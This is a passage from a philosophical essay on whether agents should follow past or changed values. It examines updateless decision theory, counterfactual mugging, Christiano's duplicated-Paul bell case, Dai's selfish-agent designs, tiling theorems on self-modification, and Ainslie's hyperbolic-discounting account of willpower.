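If this is right, the accountant only learned something, like the holder of the winning lottery ticket, and has no lost values to restore. But the commenter did not think real people work this way. The model better fits an agent with completely rigid values and a method for interpreting experience that was fixed at the start than a person whose values and concepts develop together. Making V very general, for example by having it run a copy of the person thinking about ethics, would only hide inside V how people's values form.

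The two also disagreed about extreme possibilities. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a world in which a unit of resources is worth a billion to a paperclip maximizer. A stranger says he would have given the maximizer his unit in that world in return for its unit in this one, where a unit is worth 10. Judged before the maximizer learns which world it is in, the stranger's promise is worth 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000, so an updateless maximizer that believes him hands over everything it has. The commenter complained that an agent that maximises expected value this way "gets mugged everywhere". Simply forbidding the agent to have extreme beliefs would move the problem from its decisions to its beliefs.

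Ngo agreed that some offers are absurd. If a being that wanted to maximise pain pointed out that pain is easier to produce than pleasure in this world, it would be "nuts" to hand over one's resources. But he did not think that having to accept some offers meant having to accept them all. Limits on utility would help. If no quantity of paperclips could be worth more than 1,000, the stranger's promise would be worth at most 0.001. A comment on Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) makes a similar point about a far-fetched world of lizards who reward and punish what people do on Earth. Bounded utilities arguably weaken those incentives, much as a lower prior probability would.

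Anyone who wants to return to past values faces a version of this problem. A person has had many values and might have had many others. If she gives each of them some weight from an earlier standpoint, the one with the largest imagined stakes could dominate her decisions, even if she held it for only a week as a child.

### How far back to go

Ngo's third proposal leaves the date of U′ open. In 2011, the author of the argument for traditional morality asked how far he should roll back his morality, and UDT with a varying utility function has to answer the same question. The accountant might choose among several starting points:

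| Starting point | What it would ask of her | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | To carry on as an accountant | She returns to nothing |
| Age ten | To want to fight fires, unless the child accepted change | At six or fifteen she wanted something else |
| The culture that raised her | To follow whatever its members valued | They disagreed, and they never were an earlier stage of her |
| Total ignorance | Nothing definite | No preferences remain to choose with |

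In UDT's original form, the agent chooses one policy from a position of maximal ignorance and always follows it. This works in problems that stipulate the utility function, but an agent that must forget its values too has no way to rank policies. Such a policy would also be far too large for any real agent to work out. One practical alternative is *partial updatelessness*, in which the agent sets aside only some of what it knows. It might decide as if it knew slightly less than it does now, and commit itself only for the next few years.

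How much evidence the agent sets aside can determine what it does. Suppose the paperclip maximizer gradually receives evidence about which of the two worlds it is in, and the chance that it is in the paperclip world falls from 50 per cent to 20 and then to 5. At 20 per cent, trading is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 and keeping its resources is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, so it should trade. At 5 per cent, trading is worth 1 and keeping is worth 1.45, so it should refuse. Refusing becomes the better choice once the chance falls below one in eleven. A maximizer that goes back one step too few will therefore break the agreement, and UDT can't determine which step is correct without already assuming a starting point.

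Some cases suggest a starting point. The hitchhiker should go back at least to when the driver decides whether to pick her up, because that is when her policy affects what happens to her. The doctor should likewise go back to just before she took the management job. No one based a comparable decision about the accountant on a prediction of her loyalty, so her case has no such moment.

She could instead follow the preferences she had a fixed number of years earlier. Demski's 2024 post discusses a counterfactual mugging in which Omega keeps returning to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. A fully updateless agent pays for ever. An agent that always decides from what it knew a year ago would pay for a year after the toss and then stop. This seems sensible enough for money, but it gives odd results for values. If the accountant set the gap at ten years and came to love accountancy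 at twenty-two, she could not act on it until she was thirty-two. By then she might want to sail round the world, which she would have to put off until she was forty-two.

An agent could also set aside only certain kinds of knowledge. One suggestion is to ignore observations but keep the results of calculation, so that the agent is never penalised for thinking clearly. For values, this would roughly mean keeping changes that came from reasoning and reconsidering those that came from experience. This resembles the allowance for rational change in torekp's written record. But most changes involve both reasoning and experience. The accountant, for example, tried the work, noticed that she was good at it, and thought about what sort of life she wanted.

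An agent may not even be able to set aside one piece of knowledge at a time. Ngo contrasted forgetting whether the millionth digit of pi is odd with forgetting that there are infinitely many primes. A person could forget the first fact and remain much the same, but to forget the second she would also have to forget a good deal of other mathematics. Adult values are often tied to other knowledge in the same way. Someone who tried to judge as she did at ten might have to set aside most of what she now understands about work, money and other people.

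Macé, Clifton and SMK, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, offer a way to give an earlier self some of that understanding. Agents with limited minds can fail to think of a possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely. In their version of the theory, an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility revises its prior and uses the revised prior to reassess its earlier commitments. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* adds that the agent might also revise its prior through philosophical reflection on how to set one.

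The child had probably never imagined that anyone could love accountancy. An open-minded accountant would ask what the child would have wanted if she had known this could happen, and the answer might well be more favourable to the adult. But this revision changes the prior, not U′. A child who understood accountancy perfectly could still prefer to fight fires. If the accountant keeps improving the child's judgement until the two agree, she is consulting her own current preferences instead of the child's.

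The case for returning to the values of one's childhood or culture must also account for how people form their earliest commitments. Ngo compares a commitment to a part of the mind that still influences decisions but no longer learns. He makes the "somewhat provocative" suggestion that trauma is evolution's way of implementing UDT. A person frightened into conformity when young may go on obeying long after she has better options, which helps her culture to survive. Ngo notes that such commitments serve people badly in many ways because people make them before they know the alternatives, and an early starting point has the same weakness.

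A partially updateless agent therefore has to choose which earlier self to follow, and it needs some set of values to make that choice. If the accountant uses her present values, she will pick a starting point that suits an accountant, and if she uses the child's, she has already decided in the child's favour. One suggestion is that she should judge each earlier self by what sort of agent it was, before she sees what it recommends. That would stop her from picking whichever self gives the most convenient advice, but she would still have to decide which qualities make a self worth following.

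She could also decline to follow any of them. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* defends this position using the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, on which a person at different times is not, in principle, a single decision-maker. On this view, the accountant has no duty of consistency toward the child, and the right distance to go back is zero. She could still act for the child's sake if her present values favoured it, as she might for anyone else whose hopes she knew.

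## A person who stops caring about their other possible selves

New information can change what a person cares about as well as what she believes. Christiano, who invented the creature whose goals change every midnight, gives an example from his own preferences. At seven in the morning, he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a bell will ring at eight. He would be indifferent about whether the version of him who hears the bell or the version who doesn't should stub his toe. At one minute past eight, having heard the bell, he would strongly prefer that the other version stub his toe.

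One could reply that only his beliefs have changed. He cared about Paul all along and has now learned which Paul is real, as the holder of two lottery tickets learns which one has won. Christiano therefore changes the example so that both Pauls are real. At seven, someone duplicates him and takes the two copies to different cities, and the bell will ring in only one of them. Until eight, neither copy knows which city he is in, and each cares equally about the happiness of the Paul who will hear the bell and the Paul who won't. After eight, each cares far more about his own happiness.

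Before the duplication, Paul knows exactly who he is and cares about both of the people he will become. Some time between the copying and the bell, his concern narrows to one of them. This counts against the idea that each copy cared about "me" throughout and was merely unsure which Paul that was. Someone could still reply that Paul was always going to become one particular copy and didn't know which. Christiano doubts that there is any such fact, but he thinks it matters little whether there is. Either Paul's preferences change, or they stay fixed and refer to "the real me", a phrase whose meaning changes.

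Neither description removes the conflict between the earlier and later selves. In a comment on Wei Dai's 2011 post *Where do selfish values come from?*, an egoist is about to be duplicated, and one copy will have to choose between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the duplication, the egoist wants that copy to choose the 2 units, but the copy takes the 1 unit for himself.

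Christiano presents the narrowing as a fact about himself that many people probably share, not as a requirement of rationality. Another mind might care about all its copies forever. Even in his own case, the narrowing affects some goods more than others. Copies who want money only to do good with it will each pay $1 to give the other $2, both before and after the bell, because the other can spend it just as well. When there is only one Paul and one city, an altruist must also decide whether he still cares about the people in the world where the bell stayed silent. Christiano finds that intuitions about this differ. For some people, it matters whether the bell depended on chance, in which case distant copies might be hearing silence, or on a logical fact that nobody had worked out.

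### The empty box

Christiano uses the bell to reinterpret the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In his version, the small box always holds $1,000. The predictor puts $10,000 in the big box if it expects the player to leave the small box regardless of what she sees in the big one, and otherwise puts in nothing. If the predictor is always right, her four possible policies have these results:

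| If the big box is empty | If the big box is full | What she finds | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | Full box | $10,000 |
| Take the small box | Leave the small box | Empty box | $1,000 |
| Take the small box | Take the small box | Empty box | $1,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take the small box | Empty box | $0 |

One commenter thought a spiteful player could use the last policy to prove any predictor wrong. Others replied that the predictor considers what she would do in both situations and leaves the box empty, so she only costs herself money.

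Before she looks, the player prefers to be someone who always leaves the small box. This holds as long as the predictor is right with a probability r of more than 0.55, because always leaving the box is worth $10,000r and always taking it is worth $1,000r + $11,000(1 − r).

Suppose she then looks and sees an empty box. She can have $1,000 or nothing. Under UDT she takes nothing, while under causal and evidential decision theory she takes the $1,000. Christiano thinks that if she cares only about her own future experiences, she has a pretty good case for taking it, since there is no possible future in which she sees an empty box and still receives the $10,000.

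In his view, her situation has the same structure as the creature's at midnight. Before she looked, she cared about every version of herself in proportion to its probability. When she sees the empty box, she stops caring about the versions who see a full one. She would have liked to prevent this, and unlike the creature she could have, by closing her eyes, because the change is caused by information rather than the passage of time. One commenter added, as a correction, that leaving the small box would not make any full-box version richer, only more likely to exist. The earlier self must therefore have cared about which versions of her would exist, and not just about how well each one would do.

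Schwarz would not blame her for failing to carry out the plan that looked best beforehand. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, he expects that an agent whose preferences at different points are not aligned will make choices that don't add up to the best plan, as two people do in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How much of the dispute is about preferences

Christiano concludes that the apparent disagreement between evidential decision theory and UDT is better explained as a difference in what agents want than in how they should decide. Some simple algebra supports him. Let h₁ be how well things go for Paul if the bell rings and h₂ how well they go if it does not. Each outcome has a probability, p₁ or p₂, and a weight for how much he cares about it, c₁ or c₂. The value of a plan is then

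p₁c₁h₁ + p₂c₂h₂.

An ordinary evidential reasoner who hears the bell sets p₂ to zero. Someone who keeps the original probabilities but no longer cares about the silent world sets c₂ to zero. The second term disappears in both cases, so the two always make the same choices, and nobody could tell from those choices which one had changed values.

The contrast is clearest if the predictor runs detailed simulations of the player. One simulated version sees the big box empty, another sees it full, and the real player sees whatever the predictor has put there. Suppose a version sees the big box empty, and would leave the small box if the big one were full. If she takes the $1,000, the real player also sees an empty box, so she has an even chance of being the real player and can expect $500. If she leaves it, the real player sees a full box and collects $10,000, but she must then be a simulation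 and gets nothing.

A player who cares only about herself should take the small box, while one who wants money for good causes should leave it, because leaving it raises the real player's winnings from $1,000 to $10,000. The two can agree on every fact and use the same evidential rule. A commenter objected that the altruist is also guessing why someone is simulating her, since a different experimenter might reward players who take the box. But this uncertainty is about the facts, and two players who resolve it the same way can still want different things.

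Taken to its limit, the altruist's reasoning would stop her from ever fully ruling anything out, because she might always exist only in someone else's hypothetical. Christiano thinks causal, evidential and updateless agents would then all act alike if they had no indexical values. He accepts this reasoning only in part. He is unsure whether the worlds he seems to have ruled out are unreal or his own world is the imaginary one.

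This diagnosis applies to the dispute about updating, but not to the older dispute between causal and evidential theorists. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that an agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its exact copy should cooperate even if it wants money only for itself. He thinks the argument works equally well before and after the copying.

Selves who have stopped caring about each other may therefore still treat each other well. If two copies of Paul must each choose between 1 unit for himself and 2 units for the other, and they reason alike, both will choose to give and each will get 2 units instead of 1. Christiano thinks such arguments, together with moral ones, are enough to recover a high degree of altruism between copies. These arguments give less reason for altruism in the example in the comment on Dai's post, where only one copy has a choice.

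Dai thinks the dispute involves real issues as well as preferences. He finds it puzzling that a person who cares only about the real world would ever want to bind her later self, who knows more about which world is real. An opponent of UDT replied that the later self has different incentives because she has learned more, and that calling this a difference in values is confusing.

Demski objects to treating the earlier and later choices as answers to separate questions. He sees an agent as a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice should not set them against each other. This is a reason to avoid a split, but it does not determine whether the self before the bell or the self after it should give way once a split has happened.

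### Dai's three designs for a selfish agent

Dai's post asks how an agent could come to care about itself more than others, and describes three designs:

- A *perception-based* agent values certain things in its own experience. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that seeks reward through its own inputs, is an example.
- A *fixed-description* agent uses UDT and has a utility function over the whole world that never changes. The function contains a detailed description of the agent and gives special weight to whoever fits it.
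- A *narrowing* agent begins by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

Christiano at eight o'clock resembles the narrowing agent. Dai says that the narrowing and perception-based designs are not reflectively consistent, because both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Before the coin lands, each would want its later self to pay but can foresee that it will refuse, so it would choose to become a different kind of agent. Each refuses because it has removed the second term in the formula, in one of the two possible ways. The perception-based agent has dropped the other outcome from its probabilities, and the narrowing agent has dropped the people in that outcome from its utility function.

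Several readers of the post doubted that AIXI has a definite answer to the mugging, since it is unclear how anyone would explain the problem to it. The choice between 1 unit and 2 avoids this difficulty. A perception-based egoist who is about to be duplicated would want to stop being an egoist of this kind, because the copy that makes the choice will feel only its own pleasure.

The fixed-description agent passes the test because it wants the same outcomes before and after every observation. But Dai does not think people can have started out this way, since nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. One commenter thought a pointer would be enough. A goal could refer to whoever has this brain, just as a stored file address picks out the right data as long as it stays on the same computer. This seems a plausible account of ordinary selfishness, but the original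 problem returns after a duplication, because each copy's pointer picks out a different person.

### Freezing or rewinding

An agent whose values narrow when it makes observations can examine itself and see that they will narrow again. Dai thinks an AI of this kind would turn itself into a fixed-description agent with a permanent copy of its current values. A human might not, because people judge themselves by what Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy", and a person could decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake. She might then think she ought to rewind them to what they were. Dai does not decide between freezing values, rewinding them and leaving things as they are.

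Suppose the Paul who hears the bell will have to choose ten times between 1 unit for himself and 2 units for the other copy. At one minute past eight he can first freeze his values or rewind them to seven o'clock. The results are:

| | Units for himself | Units for the other copy | Value by his concerns at seven | Value by his concerns after the bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
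| Rewind | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

At seven he would gladly have made sure that his later self kept the broader concern, because this would have doubled the total. If he returned to that concern at one minute past eight, he would lose everything he now wants from the ten choices.

Freezing his values can still do some good by his current standards. Suppose someone will duplicate him again at nine, and a second bell will distinguish those two copies at ten. At one minute past eight he cares about both of them, and freezing his values then will ensure that he continues to, but it will not make him care again about the Paul in the silent city.

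Christiano makes the same distinction in answering a question from Dai. He says that a person should resolve, if possible, to keep caring about copies even after learning which one she is, but he does not think she would "particularly want to rewind values to before prior changes". He also does not see much of an argument from reflective stability for leaving the small box after seeing that the big one is empty. Freezing a narrowed self's values makes it just as stable as rewinding them would, as with the creature on Tuesday.

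A similar asymmetry arises for causal agents that rewrite how they decide because they expect to face Newcomb's problem. dxu, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, pointed out that they would then take one box only if the predictor examined them *after* the change. If it had examined them earlier, they would still take both, even if it could have foreseen the change. With the original prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, suppose one predictor fills its boxes on Monday, a causal agent called Alice changes her method on Wednesday, and another predictor fills its boxes on Friday. She wins $1,000 from the first predictor's game and $1,000,000 from the second's.

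Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, suggested in the same discussion that a causal agent could be described as not caring about events it can no longer affect. Such events accumulate, so the agent gradually loses parts of its values. Changing how it makes decisions "stops further loss, but doesn't reverse past loss". To recover Monday's million, Alice would have to make a trade for the sake of something she had stopped caring about by Wednesday. According to dxu, this is not sane behaviour and means that a causal agent can never completely repair itself. Someone who already accepts UDT can agree, but Alice does not have that theory's standard to judge by when she makes the change.

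The person in Dai's post who thinks her narrowing was a mistake judges it by her belief that learning which copy she is should make no difference to how much each copy matters. She holds that belief now, so she has an ordinary present reason to treat the other copy well. She may also want to go back only part of the way. Dai notes that someone who went back to before her first observation would no longer be selfish at all, and would care as much about a stranger's toe as about her own.

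The narrowing agent begins by caring about everyone because Dai designed it that way, but real people may have no such starting point to return to. One commenter, drawing on developmental psychology, suggested that an infant first forms the concept of a person and then learns concern for itself and for others at different rates, depending on how strongly it catches other people's emotions. If this is right, a person who returned to their earliest values would care about very little, rather than about everyone. Another commenter wondered whether people are selfish only because they implicitly assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. Anyone who gave up that assumption would be correcting a false belief rather than restoring an old value.

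### What the tiling theorems cover

Research on self-modifying agents describes more exactly when an agent will leave its successors unchanged. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description by Demski (2024), considers a "predecessor" that can alter a "successor", usually the same agent at a later time. A set of properties *tiles* if agents that have it will not choose to change it, so that it repeats over time like tiles on a floor. In *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), the earlier agent trusts the later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the later agent.

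Demski and colleagues consider an agent with a prior, a utility function and a set of possible policies. Some of its actions are self-modifications, which force it to respond in a particular way to some observation. Every policy that includes such actions has a corresponding "effective" policy that produces the same outward behaviour without them. For example, a robot that would rewire itself with a soldering iron could pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have acted.

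Their simplest theorem concerns the later form of UDT, which chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes *policy fairness*, meaning that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective version, which produces the same outward behaviour without the modification. By policy fairness, the two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, and the agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

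The original form of UDT, which chooses one action at a time, has the coordination problem that led Dai to revise it. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, then forgets which it pressed and has to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4 and green only $2, so it presses red. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself. The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that, whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each action in that policy to be at least as good as the one it would take. The agent then never strictly prefers to modify itself, but Demski and colleagues concede that this result depends mostly on the assumption.

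For the third theorem, the agent knows only that it will follow UDT in future, and not what it will do. In exchange, the theorem needs stronger assumptions elsewhere:

- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot force further modifications.
- A self-modification is worth the same as pretending to make it when the agent would respond in the new way anyway.
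- The agent expects a later choice of the best action to turn out at least as well as the best result it can now calculate.
- Its best response to one observation remains best when it also takes its response to another into account.

The agent again never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification severe. They compare the assumption about later choices to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is.

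All three theorems use a single utility function to evaluate the agent's choices throughout, so they do not cover Paul's change of values at the bell. At seven he cares about both copies and can foresee that the copy with the choice will take 1 unit instead of giving 2. He does not trust that copy and would modify him if he could, which gives him a reason to preserve his current values. If he later freezes his narrower values and follows UDT, the theorems can apply from then on, with the narrower utility function. Where their assumptions hold, he has no strict preference for any self-modification, including a return to the concerns he had at seven.

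According to *Seeking Collaborators*, the most accessible open problems mainly concern agents whose values are "entirely pinned down". Demski hoped to extend the theory to agents unsure of their values and to systems that serve several parties with different values. Such an extension might cover a predecessor and a successor who want different things, but it would still have to specify whose utility function determines whether a modification is an improvement.

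Even if Paul did owe something to his earlier self, he might not need to restore his old values. If policy fairness holds, policies with the same outward behaviour are equally good, so he could gain just as much by keeping his present values and treating the other copy as he would have at seven. Restoring his old values could be strictly better only if fairness failed, for example because someone rewarded him for the inner change itself.

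## A drinker whose preferences shift every evening

Every morning, a woman prefers to stay sober that night. By eight in the evening she prefers to drink, and the next morning she wishes she hadn't. Christiano's creature had no reason to expect to ever love art again, but the drinker's morning preference comes back within hours, so if keeping to an earlier preference is ever reasonable, it should be reasonable for her.

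### How the preference reverses

Economists traditionally assume that people discount delayed rewards exponentially, so that each extra hour of delay removes the same proportion of a reward's value. Two rewards then keep the same relative value as they approach, and a preference between them never reverses merely because time passes. Experiments on people and animals fit a different curve better. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, the present value of a reward is

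V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is its value if it came at once, D is the delay and k measures impatience. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

Suppose that a night's drinking is worth 40 units to the woman at eight in the evening, a clear head is worth 100 at eight the next morning, and k is 0.2 per hour. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| Time | Value of drinking tonight | Value of a clear head tomorrow |
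|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 11.8 | 17.2 |
| 5 p.m. | 25 | 25 |
| 8 p.m. | 40 | 29.4 |

The drinker's preference reverses at five o'clock, although she has learned nothing new about drink or hangovers and hasn't changed her mind about how good either reward will be when it arrives. This is a milder change than the creature's.

Harrison and Lau, in *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?*, object that people in these experiments may take the earlier money because they doubt that the later payment will come. That may explain some of the results, but pigeons also reverse their preferences, and they are unlikely to do so because they distrust the experimenter.

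### Tonight's drink as a test case

The psychiatrist George Ainslie uses hyperbolic discount curves to explain willpower. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012), he argues that a person can resist temptation without turning her attention away from it if she treats her present choice as a sign of how she will choose in the future.

Suppose the drinker looks ahead over seven evenings. At eight o'clock tonight, drinking on all seven is worth 58.2 units to her, and staying sober on all seven is worth 66.1. She prefers to drink tonight, but she prefers sobriety on the later evenings by a larger total margin, because both the drinks and the clear mornings are still distant. If she discounted exponentially, adding more evenings would multiply both totals by the same factor and leave her choice unchanged.

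By her preferences at eight o'clock, she would do even better to drink tonight and stay sober on the other six evenings, which is worth 76.7. So she has a reason to abstain only if drinking tonight makes later sobriety less likely. Let p be the probability that she stays sober on each later evening if she abstains tonight, and q the probability if she drinks. She loses 10.6 units by abstaining tonight, and six sober evenings are worth 18.5 units more to her than six evenings of drinking. She should therefore abstain when p − q is more than about 0.57, which is the same form of condition as for the creature's correlated choices.

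Ainslie illustrates the point with a thought experiment from his colleague John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Resisting then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. In both cases p equals q. The smoker has a reason to refuse the cigarette only if her future smoking is not already settled.

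The account also explains why people look for loopholes. An alcoholic may reason that drinking on New Year's Eve would be little evidence of how she will behave for the rest of the year, in effect claiming that q is nearly as high as p. But she could make the same argument about her birthday, or about Saturdays. Ainslie thinks the line between some drinking and none is easier to defend than any line between one diet and another. He cites studies in which about half of alcoholics manage to quit, while only 5 per cent of overweight dieters lose weight long term. He similarly interprets the advice of groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous that members should admit they are helpless, since a member who believes that any drink leads to a complete loss of control has set q close to zero.

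### The evidence for self-prediction

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested part of this account on students, who chose between a smaller, earlier sum of money and a larger, later one. As Ainslie describes the experiment, an auction first found the smallest early sum that each student strictly preferred to the larger one. The students then faced five such choices at fixed intervals, under one of three conditions:

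- *Free*: they made each choice when it came up.
- *Forced*: they made one choice at the start that settled all five.
- *Suggested*: they chose freely each time, but the experimenters told them that the present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time.

Far more students chose the larger sums in the forced condition than in the free one, and the suggested condition fell in between. The pattern was the same with slices of pizza. Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues later used a similar design with students, half of whom smoked. The smokers became more patient in the forced and suggested conditions, but the non-smokers did not. Ainslie and Monterosso also found that rats choosing between amounts of sugar water were more patient when one choice covered three trials. A systematic review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, counts four experiments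 on bundling choices, three of them with positive results.

The forced condition and the rat experiments show that people and animals choose more patiently when one choice determines a whole series of choices. The drinker cannot make such a choice, because she can stay sober tonight and still drink tomorrow. Only the suggested condition resembles her situation, but the students in it may have taken the experimenters' remark as advice. Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, concedes that this part of his theory "does not lend itself to experimental test" and relies mainly on thought experiments. His account is therefore plausible, but much less well supported than hyperbolic discounting.

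### Is this a correlated decision?

Ainslie (2007) uses Newcomb's problem, among other thought experiments, to test theories of the will. The drinker's case resembles it because she abstains partly for the evidence this gives her that she abstains on other evenings. Her selves on those evenings are also more likely to be correlated than Monday and Tuesday were, since they have the same tastes and face the same choice.

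Tonight's choice is also linked to tomorrow's causally. If she drinks tonight, she will remember it tomorrow, have less confidence in her resolution and see less point in keeping it. Ainslie compares the selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that later selves do not retaliate. They give up because cooperating no longer seems worth the effort. A causal decision theorist can therefore have willpower too. The first link would exist without the causal one only if the drinker knew that she would forget tonight's choice by morning. A causal agent would then lose this reason to abstain, while an evidential agent, or one following TDT, might still have one. Most people remember their lapses, so ordinary willpower is not evidence that they reason as TDT recommends.

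In either case, she abstains because even at eight in the evening she wants to be sober next week, not out of loyalty to the self who made a resolution at breakfast.

### Resolute choice

The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier have defended a more direct form of loyalty to earlier plans. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) explains their arguments with the example of a worker on a coffee break. At the start, she prefers watching one TV episode to watching none, and prefers none to two, because two would leave her work unfinished. After one episode, she prefers to watch a second, though she still prefers having watched one to having watched none. Later her original preferences return.

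If she foresees the change and expects to act on it, she will watch nothing, even though she prefers one episode to none at every moment. McClennen's *resolute* agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset, which is to watch one episode, and carries it out. By her preferences at each stage, she then does better than if she had always acted on her preferences at the time.

Gauthier reaches a similar conclusion by assessing ways of deliberating instead of single acts. On his view, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating recommends it. He proposes that someone who has made a resolution should compare the result of keeping it with that of never having made it. After the first episode, the worker compares one episode with none, prefers one, and so stops.

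An argument of this kind may also require strange behaviour. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a billionaire will pay someone $1,000,000 for *intending* at midnight to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day. By the afternoon she has either won the money or missed it, so drinking gains her nothing. Gauthier and McClennen hold that if she did well to adopt the plan, she should drink. Many philosophers count this against their theories.

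Michael Bratman thinks a planner should, other things equal, avoid changing a plan in ways she will later regret. The drinker who gives in will regret it, so she should keep her resolution. The accountant who once wanted to fight fires will have no such regret, so this rule gives her no reason to return to her old values. Bratman has since suggested that when rationality calls for keeping a plan, there may be rational pressure to change one's current preferences to fit it. That would be a small case of returning to past values, although the drinker's old preference will come back anyway if she waits until morning.

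### "Just this one exception"

Resolute choice requires an agent to act against what she prefers at the moment of acting. Its defenders argue that she does better by her own standards if she can do this, but in a case of temptation those standards have shifted. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* presses this objection against Gauthier, who first developed his argument for two farmers who could help each other with the harvest. The farmers' preferences stay the same throughout, but a tempted worker's preferences change, so that after watching one episode she ranks highest a way of deliberating that lets her watch another.

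Gauthier later pointed out that a tempted person often still wants to resist similar temptations on other days. This is true of the drinker, so she has a reason to prefer constant sobriety to constant drinking. But she would like a rule with an exception for tonight even better, as we saw from the figure of 76.7. Taking effective means to her ends doesn't require her to treat similar evenings alike.

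McClennen's argument has a related difficulty if he treats the stages of a person as partners. If they are separate agents, the evening self never agreed to the morning's plan, like a farmer whose neighbour harvested half his field unasked while he was away. If they are one agent, the drinker has changed her mind, and people do not usually owe it to themselves to carry out plans they no longer want.

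This objection seems to defeat only the idea that an earlier plan has authority of its own. It does not apply to Ainslie's drinker, who never acts against her present preference. If she believes that making an exception tonight would ruin the following week, she prefers, all things considered, to abstain.

A simpler reason to resist is also available: a preference that disappears by morning may be a poor guide to what the drinker wants even at eight in the evening. If her underlying aims favour sobriety throughout, she should stay sober because that best serves them. However, temporary preferences are not always the mistaken ones. A woman who resolved to give birth without pain relief may ask for an epidural during labour, and her request may reflect what she cares about better than her resolution did.

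### Whether rationality requires consistency over time

All these defences of resolution assume that something is wrong with a person whose choices at different times defeat one another, like the player who paid two pennies and left a switch where it started. A *synchronic* requirement concerns how an agent's attitudes and choices fit together at one time, and a *diachronic* requirement how they fit together across time. The player seems to break a diachronic requirement, although each payment suited her when she made it.

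Brian Hedden denies that there are any fundamental requirements of this kind. In *Time-slice rationality*, he argues that, when we evaluate rationality, two time slices of one person (the person at two different moments) relate to each other much as time slices of different people do. One argument for this view, as Ryan Doody presents it in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (2019), is that rationality concerns what makes sense from an agent's present perspective, which includes what she wanted last week only if she now cares about it. Doody suggests that consistency seems obligatory because people want to tell flattering but believable stories about themselves, and careless reversals spoil the story. This is a present desire, so an accountant who wants her life to make a good story might join a volunteer fire crew for that reason, without owing the child anything.

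DiGiovanni uses time-slice rationality to argue against updateless decision theory (UDT). Suppose someone plans to take one box in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If her earlier self can bind her to the plan, it should, and she then needs no special theory to carry it out. But merely intending to take one box does not bind her, and once she sees the million dollars, taking both boxes is better from her current perspective. The reply that she is choosing a policy, and that one-boxing is the best policy, relies on a perspective that is still uncertain about what the boxes contain. DiGiovanni thinks this reply assumes what UDT has to prove.

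Carlsmith appeals to the opposite intuition about the hitchhiker. In the desert, she would gladly arrange for a bomb to blow off her arm if she failed to pay, so Carlsmith asks why she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why the hitchhiker's mother, meeting a frail and harmless driver in the city, doesn't burn $5 because he demands it. The mother wants the hitchhiker to live as much as the hitchhiker does, but burning the money would no longer help.

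He accepts that resolutions often work in ordinary life. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to turn round and go home. He also grants that it may be reasonable for people to convince themselves of updatelessness beforehand, if the belief would make them act in ways that benefit them. He objects that people extend this justification to cases in which no earlier self existed to make the commitment, or mistake an intention they could still abandon for a real commitment.

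*Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) gives the best reply to him. Agents who always choose what is best from their present perspective can expect to do worse when others can reliably predict their choices. Predictors leave them in the desert or with an empty box. Greene thinks a theory of rationality should help people get what they value, given their beliefs. He therefore recommends *inceptive maximization*, which means following the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning. People who do this end up with more of what they want, though consulting a past perspective may look odd.

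This reply is persuasive when the agent wants the same thing throughout, as the hitchhiker does. DiGiovanni can still answer that the hitchhiker gains from having been predictable in the right way, and that nothing he does in the city adds to that gain. The disagreement seems to be about whether a theory of rationality should assess single choices or the sort of agent who makes them, and probably neither side can settle it by comparing how much agents gain.

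Greene's argument is less helpful when values change, because it concerns how to pursue fixed goals. Once the earlier and later selves have different goals, there is no single measure of success. This matters little for the drinker, who spends most of the day wanting to be sober, but a great deal for the accountant, who would succeed by her own standards and fail by the child's.

### When the old preference does not come back

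If the drinker permanently stops caring about clear mornings, seven sober mornings are worth nothing to her, so a lapse tonight puts nothing at risk. She can still predict her later choices, but she has no wish to improve them. Ainslie's mechanism works only if her successive selves disagree about tonight but agree about most other nights.

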